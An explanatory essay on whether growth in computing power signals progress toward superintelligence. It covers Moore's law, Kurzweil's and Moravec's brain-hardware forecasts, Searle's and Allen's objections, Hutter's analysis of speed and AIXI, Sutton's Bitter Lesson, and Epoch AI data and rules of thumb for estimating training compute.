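# Computer intelligence and computer capability in judging progress toward superintelligence

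## What computing power, ability and intelligence mean

Computing power is how many operations machines can perform, how fast they perform them and at what cost. It has grown by a factor of billions since the 1940s. Engineers can measure it much more easily than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People often use the growth of computing power to predict when such a machine will arrive, but whether this helps depends on how operations produce intelligence.

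Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates the difference between these terms. Its computing power allowed it to examine 200 million chess positions a second. Its ability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone tests it, was playing chess well enough to beat Kasparov. Intelligence is broader, meaning general competence at reaching goals or learning new tasks, and Deep Blue had almost none by that standard. It could not have learned a new card game, as Kasparov could have in an evening, because its engineers had built it only to play chess.

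IBM's Deep Blue needed more than speed to play chess well. The philosopher John Searle, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1999, described how it followed moves and replies about twelve levels deep and then used a "scoring function" to give each final position a number. IBM's team had built that function from some 8,000 factors, such as a lost queen or how freely the pieces could move. With a bad scoring function, Deep Blue would have played badly even while examining 200 million positions a second.

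Many sources call ability "capability", but in older material that word often means the power of the machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it both ways in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He used "One Human Brain capability" for an amount of hardware, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Later in the essay, he warned that hardware of that size would not automatically give "human levels of capability", which included creativity, musical aptitude, moving through the world and responding to emotion. The second sense is now the usual one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists holding a conversation, debugging code and solving graduate-level mathematics problems among the capabilities of current systems.

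### From Moore's law to machine intelligence

Moore's law is a large part of why people tend to treat computing power as intelligence. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in the mid-1960s that the number of transistors manufacturers fitted onto a chip was doubling at a regular pace, and in the mid-1970s he put the doubling time at 24 months. Strictly, the law counts transistors, but most people know the looser version that Searle gave, in which the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of performance between the first programmable computers of the Second World War and 2001, which amounts to an increase of more than four billion times.

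Kurzweil thought Moore's law was too narrow. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. In the four decades after 1910, this figure took three years to double. From 1950 to 1966 it took two years, and by 2001 it took only one. The growth continued as computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, then to integrated circuits. He therefore expected it to continue after Moore's law ended, which he predicted would happen by 2019.

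He also described the pattern with a simple mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. V is proportional to W, because better knowledge gives better machines. W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better machines help engineers learn more. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve becomes a double exponential.

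Kurzweil then compared this curve with the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives the 2 × 10^16 above. From the curve, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. Other estimates of the brain's computing power differ from his by large factors, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, even a hundredfold error shifts the dates by less than seven years.

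The model has no variable for what a computer can do once it is built, and this omission matters more than any error in the brain estimate. W represents knowledge of how to build computers, so the model's dates are for hardware. Reading 2023 as the year when a thousand dollars buys a mind requires the added premise that a computer with the brain's computing power would also have its intelligence.

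In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Searle asked, "Why does increase in computing power automatically generate increased intelligence?" He took the book's answer to be that intelligence consists of getting the right formulas in the right combination and applying them over and over until the problem is solved. On this view, fast machines can do the repetition, but scientists still have to find the formulas, which Kurzweil expected them to do within a few more decades.

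Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the next month that Searle had attacked a caricature. He wrote that adequate computing power was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" of human-level intelligence, and that the book's main thesis was that scientists were learning how to organise the hardware by reverse engineering the brain. The 2001 essay makes the same reservation. Kurzweil claimed that the software would arrive at about the same time as the hardware, not that fast chips would become intelligent on their own.

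That is still a large claim, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the case for it from a later book. Kurzweil argued that researchers already understood the brain fairly well, that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and databases of scans about as fast, and that working models soon followed the data. These doublings are again in equipment and records, and the dispute is over whether understanding keeps pace with them. Kurzweil conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was "more controversial" than the hardware.

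Searle's dispute with Kurzweil was mostly about consciousness. He granted, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but denied that any of it showed they were conscious. He separated two senses of "intelligence". The first requires a mental life, which he thought no pocket calculator or chess computer had. The second requires only better results, and in that sense he was willing to call the chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov. Tests of AI systems measure results, so they bear on the second sense but don't help settle the argument about consciousness.

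### How developers make a present-day model

Developers eventually produced the software by training neural networks rather than by scanning brains. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes so much arithmetic that it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the network with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct. This stage needs less computing power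 but a lot of human labour. Once the model is in use, every answer requires further computation.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Inference compute is the number of operations used when a model runs. It matters more than it once did because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Safety Report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar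 cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. The better answer took both more inference compute and a model that developers had trained to reason.

How much each stage contributes is unsettled inside the companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives most of the credit to pretraining. He regards the many other methods in use as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, points to the limits of the predictor's score in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The error measured after pretraining leaves out a lot, he notes, because it does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage that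 teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The Safety Report adds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

Searle's question is therefore more definite today than it was in 1999. A training run uses computing operations to produce ability. The amount of ability a given number of operations produces depends on the data, the training method, and how long the finished model runs before it answers.

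### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that superintelligence is approaching is usually making three claims: that computing power is growing, that machines are becoming more intelligent, and that the promised changes in research, science and the economy are happening. Each can be true without the others. Better training methods can raise ability on the same chips. An old model can change an industry because more firms adopt it. And a company can use a new data centre to serve more customers with a model no better than last year's.

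Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked computing power, ability and intelligence in a short essay of February 2025, *Three Observations*. His observations, quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*, are that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing* reported that Altman then described a world that cures all diseases and in which, within a decade, everyone can perhaps accomplish more than the most impactful person alive today.

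If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources give 1, 2 and 3 units of intelligence. On Altman's account, then, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in intelligence. The essay's impression of explosive growth comes from its last observation, which is about the economy and which no measurement of chips or models can confirm. Testing the formula would also require a scale of intelligence on which the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

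Altman compared the tenfold yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of AI with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. Moore's law is about hardware, but the price of AI can fall because chips get cheaper, methods get better, or a company accepts a thinner margin. The cause cannot be determined from the price alone.

Business figures often connect the first claim to the third and skip the second. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). *OpenAI's Financial Gamble* reports that the company's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, while revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar argues that more computing power would have brought in customers and money even faster. She may well be right, but gigawatts measure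 electricity and revenue measures sales, and both would have risen tenfold if OpenAI had run one unchanged model for ten times as many paying customers. Revenue also pays for machines, so it causes some of the growth in computing capacity.

Nine days after that post, Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reported that Friar saw a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies were capturing from it. If she is right, the second claim can be true well before the third is. OpenAI similarly separates the first claim from the second in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), which opens by denying that AI infrastructure is valuable "because it is large" and says its value comes from the more capable and cheaper intelligence it makes possible.

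It makes sense to check computing power first, because it already has units such as operations, dollars and watts. Companies supply some of the figures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its computing power, and lists the share of its research that AI performs as a separate measurement. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it must be defined before it can be measured, and the definition determines whether a machine like Deep Blue scores high or close to zero. Once both have been measured, researchers can ask how much of a gain in ability came from extra operations and how much from better methods. The changes AI is promised to bring come last, and the evidence for them has to come from laboratories, hospitals and national accounts, where a high test score may not have made any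 difference yet.

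## Why more computing power does not by itself produce intelligence

A computer that runs twice as fast reaches the same answers in half the time. The extra speed makes it more intelligent only if it does something useful with the time it saves. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined when this happens in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagined software minds in a simulated world and asked what they would gain if someone kept adding computing power.

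### Faster minds and more minds

If more computing power speeds up simulated minds and their world by the same factor, each mind still sees the same events in the same order and makes the same decisions, so nobody could notice the change from inside the simulation. If the minds could see the real world, the people outside would appear to slow down. Those people would see the simulation speed up, but nobody on either side would have become more intelligent.

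Speeding up only the minds is more useful. Each mind has longer to think between events, so it should make better decisions. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what thinking can get out of a fixed amount of information. A doctor who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait days for a bacterial culture to grow, and would spend most of the extra thought on the same symptoms. Speeding up only the world has the opposite effect. Decisions become better informed until information arrives faster than the mind can process it.

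The added computing power could also be used to run more minds. Each would have only as much computing power as before, so no individual would get smarter. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result, although a larger society makes more inventions per year and an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Whether many copies of a weak AI researcher can replace one strong one is a separate question that requires evidence from actual research.

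Hutter writes that more computing power gives more intelligent decisions only if the algorithm "puts it to good use". Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which a user can stop at any moment and which give better answers the longer they run. Some of them eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning. On realistic learning problems, their answers stop improving before they reach the best possible one, and any further computing power is wasted.

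Hutter allows that speed and intelligence may be related. If greater speed lets a chess program do more thinking and find a better move, the program has played more intelligently. But he points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and a dog whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra.

### What a doubling buys in a search

Game-playing programs let us calculate the benefit of doubling computing power. In a game where the player to move always has ten legal moves, a program that looks one turn ahead (one move by one player) has 10 positions to evaluate. Two turns ahead there are 100, four turns ahead 10,000, and six turns ahead a million. In general, a program that can evaluate N positions looks log₁₀ N turns ahead. Doubling N adds log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a turn, however fast the computer already was. Looking one full turn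 further ahead requires ten times as much computing power.

Doubling computing power helps even less in real games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so a doubling lets a program search about a fifth of a turn further ahead. In Go, the average is about 250 moves, and the gain is about an eighth of a turn.

The engineer Robert Marks makes a similar calculation in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*. If a computer needs a year to try every combination of 100,000 bits, a computer twice as fast can try every combination of 100,001 bits in the same time. After forty doublings, the computer is more than a trillion times faster but can try every combination of only 100,040 bits in a year.

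A better method can do far more than extra computing power. Alpha-beta pruning, which several AI pioneers devised independently in the 1950s, skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has found that move A improves its position, and then finds that move B lets the opponent force checkmate. It can stop examining B, because no other reply by the opponent could make B worth playing. The program still chooses the same move it would if it examined every position. In the best case, pruning cuts the number of evaluations to roughly its square root. The million evaluations that brute force needs to look six turns ahead are then enough, to within a factor of two, to look twelve turns ahead.

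Reaching twelve turns by brute force would take 10¹² evaluations, a million times as many. That is twenty doublings, or forty years of progress if computing power doubles every two years. The pruned program can search twelve turns on the old machine, but only if it examines the strongest moves first. In the worst order, pruning saves nothing. Programmers often run a shallow search first to find promising moves, so even this gain depends on some knowledge of the game.

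Pruning gets more from computing power that a program could already use, while some other methods make extra power useful in the first place. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest Go programs relied on knowledge their programmers had written in by hand, and some played no better on a faster machine. In the later 2000s, programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing out many games from it, partly at random. Go programs then began to improve steadily with each doubling of computing power, as chess programs already did.

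### Perfect play and AIXI

In some tasks, more computing power eventually stops improving performance. A phone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, which means it never loses, so a data centre cannot play any better. A computer could also play chess perfectly if it followed every possible line to the end of the game, but that calculation is too large to carry out. Chess programs can therefore keep improving towards a limit they will probably never reach.

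The scale used to measure intelligence partly determines how dramatic an improvement looks. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. If a researcher reports 1/(1−I) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the number goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. The program plays the same under both scales. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.998.

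Hutter also defined an ideal agent for the general case, called AIXI. It considers every computable world, meaning every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts its belief towards the programs that fit what it observes. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent does better than AIXI on average across all computable worlds, weighted the same way at the start, although AIXI doesn't do best in every individual world. AIXI also has the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg.

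AIXI cannot run on any real computer, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even "limit computable". This weaker standard requires only a procedure that keeps revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. A version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best reward does meet this standard.

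Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version that could in principle run. It considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a time limit t, so the total computing time is of the order t × 2^l. Each extra bit of program length doubles that time, just as in Marks's search. If l is 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters of text, 2^l has 302 digits.

AIXI partly supports the view that computing power produces intelligence, because with unlimited computation a single short definition is enough, and nobody has to teach the agent physics or English. But every real machine has limits, so the practical question is how close a method can get to AIXI's performance without an exponential amount of computation.

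### The case that hardware sets the pace

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster computers. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. At 1 MIPS, a machine vision program could follow a white line, at 10 it could track patches of grey as cruise missiles did, and at 100 it could follow a road. Similarly, programs for reading printed text recognised letters using hand-designed parts at around 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

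Moravec's best evidence is the period from 1960 to 1990, when AI researchers got no faster machines. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still had only 1 MIPS. *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter from one of his books, explains that funding fell as fast as prices, so researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s that were about as fast. AI disappointed nearly everyone in those decades. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and by 1998 machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. Chess programs improved throughout, and computer companies had always lent chess programmers their largest machines.

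Moravec attributed progress in computer chess to "a handful of good ideas", better scoring of positions, stored openings and endings, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines that programs could explore. With 35 possible moves per turn, that increase lets a brute-force search look only about four and a half turns further ahead, while a search with ideal pruning can look nine turns further.

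Moravec then estimated how much computing power a human mind would need. The retina detects edges and motion about a million times over, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 1,000 MIPS in total. The brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, so it would need 100 million MIPS, 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue had about 1/30 of that power at chess, and that Kasparov could plausibly apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to the game. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's brain, so the match does little to support his estimate.

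The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out a problem with the examples of vision, speech and chess. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because computer speed so obviously limited progress in them. They worked instead on problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with those. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

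Hanson also asked why funders shouldn't dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest, if hardware was what mattered. Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a computer that costs the same and doubles in power every year. They reach human-level AI in year 20. If the funder dismisses half of them and spends the money on computers, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers it is ready in year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error to find the methods by then, because discoveries depend partly on luck and so on the number of attempts.

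Hardware is only one of two requirements in Moravec's own model. Hanson argued that if adding researchers had no drawbacks, the model would imply that the best plan was to stop all AI research until hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. Moravec still held that computing power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

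Another commentator in the same exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, guessed that $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power without restricting it to chess. He wrote that, if so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998, and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

Twenty-one years later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more careful case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He starts from the falling cost of computation. A researcher planning a project of a few years treats the available computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computers keep getting cheaper, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the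 hand-built one.

Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks, with even less built-in knowledge, later beat the statistical methods. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. He concludes that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem able to use more computing power without limit.

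Moravec's and Sutton's views are compatible with Hutter's. Sutton says that the older approaches became a waste of time once computing power had grown and "a means was found to put it to good use", which is Hutter's condition in nearly the same words. Sutton claims that certain methods work best when computing power is plentiful, but he doesn't say how long it takes to find them. In Go, computers became faster every year while nobody had yet written programs that could use the speed.

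### Whether the methods arrive on schedule

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that finding the methods was the hard part. They were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would far surpass human abilities. They pointed out that his law of accelerating returns describes the past and may not continue to hold. Running existing software faster would not be enough, they said. Someone would have to write much smarter software, which would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

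*The Singularity Isn't Near* expects understanding of the brain to come slowly. Breakthroughs in neuroscience arrive irregularly, and each one tends to uncover more complexity and require more specialised knowledge, which the paper calls the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' page *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three routes to the software in this argument: understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he offered no measurements of progress in brain science or AI, and that without them nobody could tell whether progress would be too slow to meet that date.

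Kurzweil replied within days, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes his main points. He compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though no one can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, the overall trend in technology is predictable even though individual projects aren't. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to keep improving led them to the next technology.

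This argument works well for the price of computing, which many teams lower through many small improvements. It works less well for a missing idea. A gas is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out, but a breakthrough is a single event, so averaging can't make it predictable.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than Allen believed. If every neural circuit had a unique design, he said, the brain would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, but the genome supplies only tens of millions. The brain must therefore repeat a small number of designs many times. This limits how much there is to discover, but even a small amount of design information can take a long time to find. Moravec had tried to estimate the size of the search. He noted that evolution found intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", which he took as a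 sign that engineers could find it too.

Both sides agree that intelligence requires methods as well as computing power. Kurzweil told Edge that without the software, "you just have an extremely fast calculator". They disagree about whether researchers will reliably find those methods once the hardware exists. Cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments, and ideas that failed on small machines sometimes work on large ones. If that is usually enough to produce the methods, a chart of computing power is also a rough forecast of intelligence. If some of the necessary ideas are hard to find, the chart shows only the earliest date they could work.

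### What large learned models have settled

Progress since then has come from building software from scratch, one of the three routes that Allen and Greaves thought unlikely to reach human-level AI by 2045. Developers built today's models without first working out how people converse, write code or do mathematics. That refutes the claim that such software needs a scientific theory of cognition, and the complexity brake on neuroscience did not limit AI. Kurzweil was also wrong about the route, since he expected brain scanning to supply much of the method. However, he noted in his reply to Allen that much of AI had already advanced "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things.

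The results fit Sutton's view much better. Large models use one general learning procedure and learn grammar, chemistry and programming languages from data. Marks's pessimistic calculations, which he extended to deep learning, don't apply to these models either. Training improves a model's weights step by step, so it doesn't have to try every combination, which would be hopeless.

Sutton wanted AI systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a model trained on an enormous body of human writing contains a great deal that people have discovered. Hanson's 1998 objection looks partly right in this respect. Knowledge was a bottleneck, and computing power became so valuable for language only because people had already written so much that a general method could learn from. Moravec's answer, that intelligence needs both the operations and the terabytes,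 has held up well.

Moravec was also right that some old ideas needed better hardware. Researchers had the basic procedure for training neural networks in the 1980s, but an AI program then had about 1 MIPS, enough to train only tiny ones. He also predicted that "big computers at the factory", perhaps with a thousand times the power of the machine in a robot, would learn from large collections of examples and then copy the results to many smaller machines. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate a human when humans were so plentiful, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. Instead, companies now use enormous numbers of specialised chips to train a single model.

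Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware would not be enough, and that important advances come irregularly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A new method would produce this pattern. But companies also gave it a lot of computing power, and the timing cannot show how much each contributed.

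Anyone forecasting from hardware can test whether today's methods still improve with more computing power. It is much harder to predict how soon researchers would find a replacement if those methods stopped improving. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, it took about twenty years for a program to beat a top Go player, even though computers were getting faster the whole time.

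## Measuring the growth of computing power

Correct figures for the annual growth of computing power range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 5, depending on what is measured. The computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and the amount companies use to train a leading model grows by a factor of 5.

### What each measure is good for

Operations per second show how long a calculation will take, as long as everyone counts the same kind of operation. Moravec rated Deep Blue's special-purpose chips at 3 million MIPS when they calculated chess moves, but its general-purpose part at 1,000 MIPS. Speed ratings for AI chips are similarly ambiguous because the chips work faster on less precise numbers. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Analysts often convert other chips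 into "H100 equivalents" to add up their computing power.

Operations per dollar show how much of the growth comes from better hardware and how much from bigger budgets. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the figure for AI chips was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On average it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for computers in 2001.

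A chip's memory limits how large a model it can hold, and its bandwidth is how fast it can read that memory. Both matter a great deal when a model is writing. For each token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, the hardware has to read every weight the model uses. If the model uses 100 billion one-byte weights, or 100 gigabytes, it needs two H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Together they can read the weights about 67 times a second, but they could do the arithmetic for about 10,000 tokens in that time. Serving many users at once can close much of that gap, because each reading of the weights serves all of them, but it does not speed up any single chain of reasoning. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, therefore uses bandwidth rather than operations to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run.

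The world's total stock of AI chips limits both training compute and inference compute. The table gives Epoch AI's recent growth rates.

| Quantity | What it helps to judge | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | How fast a fixed calculation gets cheaper | 1.49 times a year since 2023 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | How much AI the world can train and run | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
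| Capacity of the largest data centre | How large a training run one site can host | About 3.3 times a year since August 2024 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | How much work agents could do | 4.6 times in one year |
| Training compute of leading language models | How large single models are becoming | 5 times a year since 2020 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. Training costs rose about 3.5 times a year, so the compute bought per dollar rose only about 1.4 times a year. Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending, as Epoch AI also found for the whole period since 2010. A forecaster who extends this curve is mostly predicting how much companies will be willing to spend.

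Training compute is also growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips, so the largest training runs take up a share of the world's capacity that roughly doubles every year, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so they still have room to expand. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips, and investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. AI 2027 projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, combining a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from making more of them.

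Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the global stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 2026 and adds that the chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The figure is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, because chip makers seldom publish exact sales.

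Data centres are easier to observe. Epoch AI records 80,000 H100 equivalents at the largest site in August 2024, and the largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so an assessor can see much of the next two years' capacity under construction. It is much harder to tell how a company will use that capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so counting chips alone would have missed more than half of the increase in agent capacity.

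### Estimating training compute

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders usually estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Nearly all of a model's parameters are its weights. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In training, a backward pass then computes how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as many operations, adding four per parameter for a total of six. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those "active" parameters.

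Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

Anyone who knows what hardware the company used can check the result. An H100 might sustain 40% of its top speed during training, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ten thousand of them would finish this run in 26 days. Colossus 2 would take a little over four hours if its owner used all of it for the run at the same efficiency.

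The rule describes pretraining and leaves out much of what developers do next. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem and then learns from them. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. If the model above generated 5 trillion tokens and learned from all of them, it would use another 4 × 10^24 operations, nearly half as much again. Developers also use computing power to generate artificial training text, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. For the small model, the rule counts the operations used in its own training but not those used to train the larger model.

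It also omits discarded experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10^26 operations at 40% efficiency costs about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Part of the rest goes to serving customers and part to research. Ignoring the experiments makes sense when comparing two finished models, but they may be the main cost of inventing the next one.

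In a rare disclosure on December 4, 2026, Kaplan said that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted the next day that Anthropic had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

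Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied there with a revised estimate of his own. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which by the rule comes to 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Neither input fell by more than half, but the result fell by a factor of four. The number of parameters affects such an estimate both directly and through the number of tokens, so errors in it are magnified.

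Kaplan's disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably exceeded 10^26. Other companies have used more compute. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26. But trends in training compute depend partly on outside estimates of unpublished runs, so an assessor should assume that any figure a company hasn't confirmed could be off by a factor of several. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with small final training runs if most of the research goes into working out how to do them.

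### The date when hardware matches the brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 operations a second, and Kurzweil at 2 × 10^16. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He compared several methods, including Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina and a physical limit on how much computation a brain can do with about 20 watts. He concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, but warned that this software might be very hard to create. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 operations a second would be needed.

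Supercomputers had reached all three central estimates of the brain's computing power by 2013. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's in 2005, its Roadrunner reached Carlsmith's in 2008, and China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's in 2013. Laboratories used these machines mainly for scientific and military simulations, and none of them developed humanlike intelligence. That did not change when the hardware became cheap. By 2023 a gaming graphics card that sold for a little over $1,000 could perform roughly 10^14 low-precision operations a second. That fits Moravec's prediction of cheap brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s, but it is about 200 times short of what Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that year.

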